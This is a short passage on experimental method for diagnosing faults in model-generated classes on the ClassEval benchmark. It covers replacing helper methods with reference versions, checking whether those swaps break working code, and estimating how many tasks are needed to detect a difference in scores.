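To test whether a method fails because of the methods it calls, an experimenter can replace those methods with reference versions. Suppose a model's deposit() fails its tests and calls two helpers, to_cents() and check_limit(). The experimenter first replaces only to_cents() and reruns the tests. If they pass, the model's to_cents() was at fault. If they still fail, the experimenter restores the model's to_cents() and replaces check_limit() instead. If neither replacement works alone, the experimenter replaces both. If the tests then pass, both helpers were wrong. If they still fail, deposit() itself has a fault, possibly in how it uses the helpers.

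Replacing helpers can also break working code, as with the all-dollars Ledger. The experimenter could measure how often this happens by making the same replacements in classes that already pass and counting how many then fail.

The experiment would need far more tasks than ClassEval has. A comparison of unrelated classes needs about 350 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between scores of 60% and 70% at the usual significance level. Using matched versions of the same task could reduce that number considerably, because the subject would be equally difficult in each condition.
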